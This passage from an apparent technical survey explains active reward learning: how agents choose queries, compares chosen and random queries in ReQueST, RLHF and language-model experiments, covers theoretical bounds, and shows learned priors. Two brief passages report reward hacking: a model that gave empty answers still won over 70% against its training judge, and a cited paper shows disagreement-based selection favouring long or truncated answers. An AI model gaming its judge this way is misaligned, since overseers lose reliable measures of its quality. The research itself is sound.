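Each label has a fixed reward. In one test, good steps were worth 1, neutral steps 0 and unsafe steps −10. If the networks on average give a step a 50% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.5, so the agent tends to avoid it.

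To construct a trajectory τ, the agent maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) scores how useful the labels would be and p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory according to the learned models:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Ideally, J would be the value of information, but calculating that requires knowing the environment where the agent will be deployed and finding the best policy after every possible answer. Reddy and colleagues instead use four simpler scores and construct a separate trajectory for each.

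| Score | What it measures | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty | How far each network's predicted label probabilities are from the ensemble's average (mean Kullback–Leibler divergence) | Finding steps whose labels would change the model |
| High reward | Sum of predicted rewards | Exposing behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good |
| Low reward | The same sum with the sign reversed | Adding examples of unsafe states |
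| Novelty | Average of −exp(−distance) between the new states and those already labelled | Covering a wide range of behaviour |

If all four networks are equally likely to be right, the uncertainty score equals the information gain from a single label about which one is right. Reddy and colleagues included the low-reward score because it helped in practice, though they don't consider it a proxy for the value of information.

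The term λ log p(τ) keeps the trajectories realistic. With λ = 0, an imagined trajectory can cross a room in one step if that raises J. A larger λ penalises such jumps. In the strictest setting, which the paper labels λ = ∞, the agent chooses only actions and possibly a starting state, and the dynamics model predicts everything that follows.

### Learning about a trap without entering it

The first control test used a square map with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner, so it could reach the goal without going near the trap. During testing, it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap. Two baseline methods asked only about trajectories that the agent had followed in the training environment. One chose actions to maximise the learned reward, and the other chose them at random.

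ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75% of runs and never reached the goal. ReQueST's agent did not always reach the goal. A chart in Leike and Reddy (2019), *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, shows a success rate of about 60% to 80%.

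The four scores led to different questions. Demonstrations had shown the agent moving up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model at first predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The high-reward queries were therefore in the far corner, and the user labelled them "neutral", which corrected the mistake before the agent could act on it. Later, the high-reward queries clustered inside the goal, the low-reward queries inside the trap, and the uncertain ones around the edges of both.

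However, Reddy and colleagues designed this test as a sanity check. They wrote the dynamics model by hand, set λ to 0, and made each query a single jump from the start to any point on the map. The test shows the value of labels for places the agent wouldn't normally reach, but it doesn't show that an agent can learn to imagine those places from experience. Their test with handwritten digits had a similar advantage. The classifier had to recognise the digits 0 to 4 when the training environment contained only 5 to 9, but the generative model had already seen all ten. When the training and test conditions were the same in these two tasks, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

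In Car Racing, a top-down video game, the agent learned its dynamics model from images. Even though the starting conditions were the same in training and testing, ReQueST's best score was near 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. The baselines' queries were repetitive and rarely showed the car off the road. Dropping the low-reward queries lowered ReQueST's performance most, because they supplied many of the off-road examples. The test still involved some risk, because the data for the dynamics model came from a car driving at random. Reddy and colleagues point out that the same model can serve many later tasks, which spreads the risk of collecting the data across those tasks, and that safe demonstrations could replace random driving.

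### Asking which reward function is best

In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the agent asks the user which of a small set of candidate reward functions leads to the best behaviour in a training environment. It can compute this behaviour without carrying it out, but needs to know how the environment works.

The method builds on inverse reward design, which treats a reward function a person writes as evidence about what they want. In the paper's example, Alice adjusts a flight-booking agent's reward function until it chooses her favourite flight, a $7 nonstop. She never thinks to penalise overnight flights, so the agent later books one she dislikes. Her final reward function shows which of the original flights she liked best, but not how she would rank the rest. The active version therefore offers her two reward functions that lead to poorer choices,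 a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight.

Let V(w, r) be the expected return, under a possible true reward function r, of the behaviour that candidate w produces. The answer model is

P(Alice chooses w | r) = exp[βV(w, r)] / Σ_w′ exp[βV(w′, r)],

where the sum runs over the candidates in the query. As usual, the agent multiplies its prior by this probability and rescales.

Suppose the two flights are otherwise alike, β is 1, and the agent considers it equally likely that Alice would pay $3 or nothing to avoid an overnight flight. If she would pay $3, the overnight flight is worth −9 to her and the daytime flight −8, so she chooses the daytime flight with probability 0.73. If she would pay nothing, the overnight flight is worth −6 and the daytime flight is still worth −8, so she chooses the daytime flight with probability 0.12. If she chooses the daytime flight, the agent's belief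 that she would pay $3 rises from 50% to 86%.

The agent chooses queries by their information gain about the true reward. Checking every possible set of five from a pool of 100 candidates would take about 75 million evaluations. Mindermann and colleagues instead start with one random candidate and repeatedly add the one that most increases the information gain, which takes about 400. They compute each candidate's behaviour in advance, so the agent does not need to plan between questions.

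They also tried "feature queries", in which the agent fixes most of the weights in a linear reward function and the user sets the rest. In the flight example, Alice might move a slider for the overnight penalty and watch the chosen flight change. Each query covers many reward functions, but the agent has to choose which weights to leave free and what values to give the others.

The experiments used simulated users and two tasks: choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and moving around a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The agent asked 20 questions about one training environment, and the researchers measured its regret in 100 new ones. Even randomly chosen small queries led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, although larger queries did better at first. Choosing the candidates by information gain reduced regret much further,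 and building the set one candidate at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random sets.

The agent could even learn a non-linear reward from questions about linear ones, as long as it considered non-linear rewards possible. An agent that wrongly assumed the true reward was linear became confident in its belief but still had high regret. The method also cannot learn about a feature missing from the training environment, because changing the feature's weight there changes nothing the user can see. For example, if Alice's original list has no overnight flights, her choices among reward functions will not reveal how much she dislikes them.

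### When people cannot judge the question

Query synthesis has long had a reputation for producing questions that people can't answer. In an early attempt to train a program to recognize handwritten digits, the program typically generated blurry images midway between, say, a 5 and a 7, which people couldn't label reliably. The program is most uncertain about such images, but they may not be digits at all. *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) lists three remedies: choosing from a pool of real examples, letting people answer "I don't know", or asking only about examples close to real ones. ReQueST's realism term is a version of the third.

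In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues found that even high values of λ produced incomprehensible trajectories. They had to start each query from a real recorded state and restrict how the imagined trajectory could continue, and the strictest setting worked best. Their simulated users could label any trajectory, so the scores don't measure how many useless answers people would give to stranger queries.

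Constructed questions can also be easier to judge than randomly generated ones. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws several reward functions from the agent's belief, finds the best trajectory for each, and shows the pair with the highest information gain. Both trajectories look purposeful because each is the best way to pursue a plausible goal. The method also searches for an environment that makes the comparison more informative, for instance by moving objects on a table or changing a road from grass to gravel.

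Tung and colleagues tested this with 25 people, who answered six questions per task. One alternative method, which showed random trajectories in random environments, had been competitive with CRED on a delivery-route task with simulated users. With people, the median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.57 for the random method and 0.78 for CRED. Participants also rated CRED's comparisons as easier, with a median of 6 out of 7 against 4.5. The researchers had told participants which preferences to express, so the study tested whether people could apply a known preference rather than work out their own.

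Merker and colleagues attached explanations to their queries. These explanations improved the learned reward more when the queries also targeted features the robot was unsure about.

### Learned world models since ReQueST

A learned simulator, or world model, can also make mistakes, and a search for uncertain or high-reward behaviour may exploit them. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Sim-OPRL, a method that learns from a fixed set of recordings. Sim-OPRL trains several dynamics models and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever they disagree, so the agent avoids places where it can't predict what would happen. Like IDRL, it then finds a good policy for each plausible reward function, and it asks about the pair of simulated trajectories whose comparison is most uncertain.

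The table shows how many comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible return, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Most uncertain pairs in the recordings | Sim-OPRL | Queries from the real environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small "star" environment | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

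In every task, Sim-OPRL did better than choosing queries from the recordings, but access to the real environment usually helped more. The theory of Pace and colleagues suggests that a more accurate dynamics model reduces the number of comparisons needed. If the target is a return within ε of the best, and errors in the dynamics model alone lower the return by ε_T, the number of comparisons grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)². For a return within 20 points of the best, a model whose errors lower the return by 10 points would require about four times as many comparisons as a perfect one.

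Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with data from people. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena. In one version, the arena had open edges it could fall from. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring to supply data for the dynamics model, but only 10 hours rating imagined clips, which they did by drawing a curve of the reward over time. The agent collected two apples on average, and training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. All the falls during ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to collect all three apples but fell more than 900 times first.

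Rahtz and colleagues also describe where the approach may fail. The dynamics model can learn about danger from states that are nearly unsafe, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor may get no such warning before the cup breaks. The approach also depends on people being able to recognise unsafe states. Their simulator wasn't accurate enough to check the finished agent before running it in the real arena.

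A person acting inside a world model may produce better queries than automatic construction does. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) compared ReQueST in Car Racing with a simpler method, in which a person drives inside the learned simulator and deliberately makes some mistakes. ReQueST took over three minutes to construct each 50-step clip, so 75 clips took about four hours. The person drove ten episodes in five minutes, and clips from those episodes were more varied and led to higher average returns for every number of labels tested. When the best model from each method was compared, the evidence of a difference in return was weak (p = 0.06 over ten trials), and time spent on the grass was no different.

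People's answers can also improve the world model itself. In *RENEW* (2026), 1,600 chosen comparisons reduced the prediction errors of world models that had already been trained. A simpler version of the method, which learned a world model from comparisons alone, needed far more. In small simulated environments with an oracle, it had learned recognisable but incorrect dynamics after 1,000 comparisons, and its predictions matched the real environment after a million.

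## Do chosen queries beat random ones?

Choosing queries takes computing time and drawing them at random takes almost none, so a selection rule is worth using only if an agent does better with it than with the same number of random queries. Some of the rules above have failed this test. In Lindner and colleagues' corridor experiments, for example, choosing clips by information gain about the reward left both simulated robots with slightly more regret than random queries did.

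### Early tests on robots and games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games from comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They drew ten times as many random pairs of clips as they needed and asked about those on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. They then repeated the training with random pairs, using 700 oracle answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Choosing by disagreement helped on some tasks, made no clear difference on others, and sometimes made the agent worse. Some of these differences may be noise, because the results average only five runs per robot task and three per game. They called disagreement a crude measure of uncertainty and suggested choosing queries by the value of information instead.

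Two other changes had clearer effects. When the agent made all its queries at the start of training, it learned only part of the reward. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Asking about single frames instead of clips meant the agent needed many more comparisons to do equally well. Similarly, in *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers with conflicting preferences, picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times the required size gave a modest gain over random picks, but the amount of behaviour shown in each query mattered much more.

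In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared several selection rules on a simulated four-legged walker, with ten runs per setting. They used PEBBLE, an algorithm that first has the agent explore without reward, so even random queries show varied behaviour. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used ensemble disagreement in all its experiments because, of the rules in B-Pref, it had most reliably produced the best policies. The B-Pref result is better for active selection than the 2017 one, but it comes from one robot and scripted answers.

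### Two properties that decide the outcome

Clarke's Oxford master's dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), tried to explain the mixed results of 2017. Most of the tests used CartPole, a simple task in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. An oracle answered the queries, and Clarke counted how many answers the agent needed to solve the task.

| Change | Result in CartPole |
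| --- | --- |
| Retrain the reward model from scratch after each batch of answers | Fewer answers needed with both random queries and information gain |
| Choose one query at a time instead of ten | Fewer answers needed with information gain |
| Try four acquisition functions and two ways of estimating uncertainty | No combination significantly better than random |
| Add 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50 pairs | Random queries did much worse, information gain about as well as before |

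The last test shows that the uncertainty estimates were good enough to avoid exact copies. They still gave no advantage in the ordinary task, which Clarke attributes to CartPole being too easy. The agent could solve it with about 30 answers, but earlier work on image classification suggested that such estimates are unreliable until a model has seen about 50 examples. On this account, the agent could solve the task before its estimates were reliable enough to choose queries well.

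Clarke then used a four-by-four grid. In the easy version, the agent only had to reach a fixed goal, and 17% of the clips from random behaviour showed it doing so. Information gain did not beat random queries, but Clarke ran this test only once. The harder version added a lava square next to the goal. Only about 1% of clips then had a positive return, about 4% had a negative return, and the rest had zero return. On this version, information gain needed fewer answers than random selection, averaged over three runs.

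Clarke concluded that active selection helps when a task meets two conditions. First, learning a good reward model must take enough answers for the uncertainty estimates to become useful. Second, the agent must produce informative behaviour often enough for some of it to appear among the candidate queries.

To illustrate the second property, suppose the agent asks about five pairs at a time, chosen from a pool of 50 random pairs. The pool contains 100 clips, while five random pairs contain 10.

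| Share of clips that are informative | Chance that five random pairs include one | Chance that the pool includes one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Choosing queries makes a large difference only when informative clips are uncommon but not extremely rare. If they are common, random queries include them anyway, and if they are extremely rare, the pool contains none for even a perfect selection rule to pick. A larger pool would help with rare clips, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of clips, so the agent cannot score them all.

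*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a similar pattern for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The agent started with 25, 50 or 100 queries and then added ten per round. Ensemble disagreement beat random selection in all three cases, but its advantage was largest at 50. Probably 25 answers were too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 were already enough for a good reward model. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that results also vary by task when the agent starts with knowledge from earlier tasks.

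### Large savings with language models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest savings. Thirty language models each respond to about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of small neural networks predicts the quality of each response and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A selection method then picks two responses to each prompt, a large language model judges which is better, and the ensemble trains on these judgments before the next batch.

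To compare the selection methods, Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model and a language model on each resulting dataset, always from the same starting point. They trained the language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. They then tested the language model on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. The table shows improvements over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

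| Method | Pair it selects | Responses judged per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Any two responses | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | The best response under each of two draws from the agent's belief | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst case, and the rival most likely to beat it | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
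| DRTS | The best response under one draw and the worst under another | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible difference in quality | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses, and one of the other three | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | The best and the worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's response, assumed better than a small model's | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

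Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as significant. By that standard, three established active methods (InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB) trained worse language models than random selection did. InfoMax's small lead over random selection in reward modelling falls just short of significance. The two methods the researchers designed, DRTS and DeltaUCB, beat random selection on both measures.

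The formulas for InfoMax and DeltaUCB show what changed. Let g be the predicted difference in quality between two responses, u the combined uncertainty about them, and s the logistic curve. The scores are

InfoMax: s(g + u) − s(g − u)

DeltaUCB: s(g + u).

With u = 1, InfoMax scores a predicted tie (g = 0) at 0.46 and a pair with g = 3 at 0.10. DeltaUCB reverses the order, scoring them 0.73 and 0.98. It therefore favours pairs in which one response is probably much better, even though the answer is easier to predict and so tends to carry less information about the reward.

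Such pairs can still be better training data. DTS and MaxMinLCB were good at finding strong responses, but they often paired two strong ones, which gave the language model little contrast to learn from. DeltaQwen produced the best language model without any queries, by relying on the fact that a large model usually writes better answers than a small one. The language-model gains are therefore weak evidence that an agent learns a reward function faster by reducing its uncertainty. The reward-model results are more relevant, and DeltaQwen did far worse than random selection on those.

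How many labels active selection saves also depends on what the data is for. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 chosen pairs, about a third fewer, to match training on the full dataset without active selection. Both new methods also did well on three other prompt collections and with two other training algorithms. With those algorithms, random selection did much better than it had with DPO, but only on large datasets.

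Choosing queries this way reduces only the amount of judging. The pipeline still generates 30 responses for each of 60,000 prompts, or 1.8 million in total, and most never appear in a selected pair. The extra generation is worthwhile if the judge is a scarce human expert, but the judge in these experiments was a language model.

### When random selection holds its own

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. They also used DPO, but the model being trained wrote all the candidate responses. Their active rule first picked the prompts where the model was most uncertain what to write, then the response pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. This rule and random selection had the same labelling budget.

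One study compared an active selection rule with random selection across 27 combinations of language model, prompt type and automated judge, with three runs of each method. A model's win rate is how often the judge preferred its responses to those of the starting model. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and the active rule in 10, although many differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Random selection was ahead in all six combinations judged by GPT-5 models. The active rule also took 181 seconds per round of querying and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

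The active rule's clearest benefit was to prevent some training runs from collapsing. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness prompts with a safety-focused judge, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random selection and hardly changed with the active rule. But this protection was unreliable. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on general instructions with a different judge, accuracy fell by 9.4 points with the active rule and rose by 1.1 with random selection.

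The rule that Oh and colleagues tested and the methods that succeeded in ActiveUltraFeedback are both designed to pick responses that differ greatly in quality. The results may differ because of where the responses come from. The thirty models of different sizes in ActiveUltraFeedback produce many pairs of strong and weak answers, while several answers from one model are likely to be more alike. Oh and colleagues make a related suggestion, that responses from the current model are already so relevant to its training that random pairs are enough. They tested only one active rule and no model with more than 7 billion parameters, so their result may not hold for other rules or much larger models.

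Active selection beat random selection in a test of process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) compared 256,000 actively selected examples with the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million. The same annotator labelled both sets, and training started from the same model. Training on the selected examples led to consistently better results on ProcessBench, which tests how well models find errors in reasoning. The model's training loss was also higher on the selected examples, which the paper takes as a sign that they were more informative. Mislabelled examples would raise the loss too, so the benchmark result is stronger evidence.

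Zhao and Jun's greedy rule also beat random selection and four other methods on Anthropic's preference data. Together, these results don't support a general preference for active or random selection on language models, but they show that a rule can fail with one pool or training method and succeed with another.

### How a good score can lead to a bad query

Some of the failures come from unreliable uncertainty estimates and a poor candidate pool, and others from redundancy within a batch. If the agent scores every pair once and asks about the top ten, it may ask ten versions of the same question, since whatever makes one pair uncertain makes similar pairs uncertain too. Random selection spreads queries across the pool. Clarke found that information gain did worse in both CartPole and the lava grid when it was used to choose ten queries at a time. Christiano and colleagues started with a much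 larger batch of 500. Retraining after each answer before choosing the next query avoids the problem, but it requires much more computing and keeps the person waiting between questions.

Selected queries can also be too close or too unclear for people to judge, and tests with oracles miss this problem. The 2017 comparison with random queries used only oracle answers. In other experiments from the same study, a set of human answers on Atari games often worked about as well as a set of oracle answers 40% smaller. With human answers, the agent never learned to finish the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

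Choosing queries by disagreement can also favour outliers, because an ensemble tends to disagree about anything unlike its training data, such as a robot lying in an odd position or a response cut off halfway through. A person may judge these cases easily, but the answers teach the agent little about the behaviour it will need. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that the prompts on which automated judges disagree may just be those that produce longer answers or answers that reach the length limit. Selecting for disagreement would then collect long and truncated answers.

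A rule that avoids outliers can still select too narrow a set of queries. In Zhao and Jun's synthetic test, this happened with the rule that always picks the query whose predicted answer is closest to a tie.

### What the theory guarantees

In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) proved a limit on how many queries an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy. Their agent first explores the environment without any reward and records the states and actions it encounters. It then asks a person to label some of those actions good or bad, learns a reward function from the answers, and plans with the recorded data.

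To choose its queries, the agent considers a set F of possible models of the person's answers. Each model f gives the probability f(z) that the person will call a state-action pair z good. The agent scores each z by

b(z) = max |f(z) − f′(z)|,

where the maximum is over all f and f′ in F that nearly agree on the queries it has already selected. It picks the z with the highest score and then recalculates the scores. This takes no answers, only the list of selected queries, so the agent can prepare the whole batch before the person sees any of it. Once it has selected a query, similar ones score lower, which also avoids the redundancy described above.

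With high probability, the agent finds a policy within ε of the best possible return. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries is at most proportional to

H · dim(F)² / Δ².

H is the number of steps in an episode, and the agent learns a separate reward function for each step. dim(F) measures how complicated the person's answers can be. It is based partly on the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest list of questions in which each answer can still surprise someone who knows the earlier answers. For a linear model with d features, dim(F) is at most proportional to d. Δ is a margin that describes the person's reliability.

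The result depends on several assumptions:

- The true reward of every action is either 0 or 1. (Kong and Yang also describe an extension to more reward levels.)
- The set F contains the correct model of the person's answers.
- For every state and action, the probability of the answer "good" differs from one half by more than Δ, and the more likely answer is correct. A person who is always right at least 80% of the time has a margin of about 0.3. At 60% the margin is about 0.1, and the bound is nine times as large.
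- The environment either has a limited number of states and actions or follows a particular linear model with known, non-negative features.

The bound contains neither ε nor any measure of how complicated the environment's transitions are, which is what Kong and Yang mean when they call the number of queries independent of the environment's complexity. A larger environment still takes longer to explore. With S states and A actions, the main term in the number of episodes is proportional to H⁴SA/ε². Making ε ten times smaller therefore requires about 100 times as much exploration but no more queries, apart from logarithmic factors. More queries aren't needed because, with only two possible rewards and a clear margin, a limited number of answers is enough to recover the rewards exactly.

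The number of queries can still grow with the environment if the reward also becomes more complex. If every state-action pair has its own unrelated reward, a linear model needs one feature per pair, so dim(F) is proportional to SA and the bound grows as (SA)². Asking about every pair often enough for the correct answers to outnumber the errors would take fewer queries. The theorem is most useful when a simple reward applies to a complicated environment, such as a robot with many possible movements and one easily described goal.

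Kong and Yang compare their bound with standard reinforcement learning, which observes a reward at every step, rather than with random queries from the same pool. They compare chosen and random queries in a simulation, where an agent needed about 70 answers with chosen queries and about 200 with random ones to come within 0.02 of the best return.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that in some problems, an agent that draws its prompts uniformly at random will, with high probability, learn a policy that is worse than the best one by a fixed amount. The proof uses a set of N prompts, one of which differs from the rest. The chance that T random draws all miss that prompt is (1 − 1/N)^T, or about 61% for 1,000 prompts and 500 draws. The theorem does not show that such problems are common in practice.

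### What a fair test must hold fixed

In a fair test, the active and random agents have the same reward model, training procedure, starting data, candidate pool, batch size, and source and number of answers. Only the rule for choosing from the pool should differ. If the active agent uses an ensemble, the random one should too, because averaging several reward models can change the result by itself. Clarke included this control, and in the lava grid the ensemble unexpectedly made random selection worse.

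*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proposes further controls for tests with language models. One control uses prompts drawn at random from the same eligible pool, and others use prompts that match the selected ones on properties such as length or initial reward. If the matched prompts work as well as those chosen for disagreement, the benefit came from long or difficult examples rather than from uncertainty. The paper's pilot experiment included only the random control.

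The test also has to compare the agents at several budgets. On Anthropic's data, one of the rules that Zhao and Jun tested ignored the answers it had collected. It did well early on and then stalled, while the closest-tie rule started poorly and improved later, so a comparison at a single budget could favour either one. The test needs repeated runs too, because results vary from run to run. Clarke needed 40 runs to get a reasonably stable average even on CartPole, a simple task.

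The final measure should come from the true reward where it is available, or otherwise from a judge not used in training. In one run by Oh and colleagues, a model ended up giving empty responses to all 16 sample prompts, yet the judge used to train it still gave it a win rate above 70%. Success at the task must also depend on the reward model. Clarke spent a week on a task called Acrobot before discovering that an agent could sometimes solve it with a reward model that had learned nothing, which made all the results for that task worthless.

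Even with all this held fixed, two methods that use the same number of answers can differ in cost. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game took about $25 of computing and $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage. At those prices, a selection rule that halved the number of answers but doubled the computing would save $18 on labour and add $25 in computing. The same rule would save money overall if the answers came from doctors, whose time costs much more.

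## How can earlier tasks supply a prior over reward functions?

In most methods so far, the agent starts each task with a vague prior that its designer wrote down. But a household robot that has worked for fifty people should be able to partly predict what the fifty-first will want. It can use the answers and demonstrations from those earlier tasks to build a learned prior, a starting belief about the next reward function.

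Earlier tasks help only if they have something in common with the new one. Researchers usually assume that all tasks, old and new, are drawn independently from one distribution. The tasks typically share states and actions but differ in their rewards. The environment may also respond differently from task to task, although Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that these responses come from a common distribution.

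The reward functions must also have something in common. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot in a home. Its destination changes with the task, but it should always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people. The robot can learn these constant requirements once, then use its queries to find out what is different about each new task.

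### How a correlation makes a useless question useful

In the two-route example, the robot treated the rewards of A, B and C as independent, so an answer about C was worthless. Suppose earlier tasks show that the rewards of B and C have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both squares hold fruit and people who like one fruit tend to like the other. The means and standard deviations stay the same, with a standard deviation of 2 for B and 3 for C.

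The covariance of B and C is 0.8 × 2 × 3 = 4.8. If the robot learns that C's reward is exactly c, its belief about B changes to

mean = (4.8 / 9)c ≈ 0.53c, variance = 4 − 4.8² / 9 = 1.44.

C still counts equally toward both routes, so the answer matters only through B. The robot switches to the right route if B's new mean is above 1, the expected reward of A. This happens when c is above 1.875. Before the robot asks, B's new mean is a Gaussian quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The value of an exact answer about C is therefore

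E[max(0, 1.6Z − 1)] = 1.6φ(0.625) − [1 − Φ(0.625)] ≈ 0.525 − 0.266 ≈ 0.26,

where Z is a standard normal variable. At a query cost of 0.1, C is now worth asking about. B is still the better question, with a value of 0.40, but C is a good substitute if the robot cannot ask about B.

The robot has to estimate the correlation from a limited number of tasks. With ten earlier tasks, the standard error is about 0.12, even if the robot knows all the earlier rewards exactly. The answer about C would be worth 0.18 if the correlation were 0.68, and 0.34 if it were 0.92.

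### Hierarchical Bayesian priors

In a hierarchical model, each task's reward function is drawn from a prior that is itself unknown. The agent starts with a hyperprior, a distribution over possible priors, and updates it with data from every task.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf applied this to demonstrations. Their model assumes that the demonstrator in each task picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp[cQ*(s, a)], where Q* is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and c measures the demonstrator's skill. Their simplest algorithm has three steps:

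1. It draws many candidate priors from the hyperprior.
2. From each candidate, it draws a reward function and a skill level for every task.
3. It weights each candidate by the probability of all the demonstrations under those draws.

The weighted candidates approximate the posterior over priors and also give an estimate of the reward in each task. Each weight is a product over tasks, so the method becomes inefficient when there are many tasks. With 20 tasks, a candidate that makes each demonstration half as likely as the best candidate does gets about a millionth of the best candidate's weight. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf suggest other sampling methods that may be more efficient. They also consider the exact form of the skill model hard to justify, so they developed a second version that needs only a prior on how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of the best one.

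For comparisons, Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes, in *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, fitted a shared prior with expectation–maximisation (EM). Their data came from people with normal and impaired hearing, who compared pairs of sounds for quality. In its simplest form, EM for a Gaussian prior alternates between two steps. It first computes each person's posterior under the current prior, with mean mⱼ and covariance Vⱼ for person j. It then updates the prior to

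μ = average of mⱼ,

Σ = average of Vⱼ + (mⱼ − μ)(mⱼ − μ)ᵀ.

The first term in Σ accounts for the remaining uncertainty about each person. Without it, people who answered only a few questions would all seem close to the average, and the prior would be too narrow. The second term measures how much people differ, including correlations like the one between B and C. The hierarchical model improved predictions of people's answers. The agent needs only μ and Σ from the earlier tasks, and it adapts to a new person by applying Bayes' rule to their answers.

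A single Gaussian prior fits badly if people fall into distinct groups. If half of them love sweet food and half hate it, the prior's mean describes someone indifferent to it, who may not exist. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an alternative based on a Dirichlet process. The method alternates between sorting demonstrations into clusters and learning one reward function for each cluster, until both stop changing.

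### A shared starting point for gradient descent

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) stores a single set of neural network weights θ rather than a distribution over all the weights. θ is chosen so that a little training on a new task produces a good model.

MAML splits the data from each earlier task T into a training set and a test set. For comparisons, the loss L is usually the negative log-probability of the answers under the Bradley–Terry model. An inner loop adapts the weights to the task with one or more gradient steps of size α:

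θ_T = θ − α∇L_T^train(θ).

An outer loop then adjusts the starting point to lower the loss after adaptation:

min over θ of Σ_T L_T^test(θ_T).

Ordinary pre-training minimises the average loss at θ itself, which can give a very different starting point. Suppose a reward model has one weight, θ, and two tasks have losses 0.9θ² and 0.1(θ − 1)², with optima at θ = 0 and θ = 1. With α = 0.5, a gradient step on the first task moves θ 90% of the way to that task's optimum, while a step on the second moves it only 10% of the way.

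| Method | Starting weight | Error on task 1 after one step | Error on task 2 after one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pre-training | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| MAML | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Pre-training produces an initialization near the first task's solution because mistakes on that task raise the average loss more. MAML produces one near the second task's solution because the first task is easy to learn from any initialization.

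The outer loop has to differentiate through the inner gradient step, which requires second derivatives of the loss. Reptile is a simpler method that avoids this. It picks a task, takes a few gradient steps on it, moves the starting point toward the result, and repeats (*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, 2025).

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* used MAML to pre-train a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks. Zhang, Sobol Mark and colleagues point out in *Meta reward learning; Multimodal rewards* that offline datasets or simulated policies can also supply this data, so people don't have to label the earlier tasks.

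### Meta-inverse reinforcement learning

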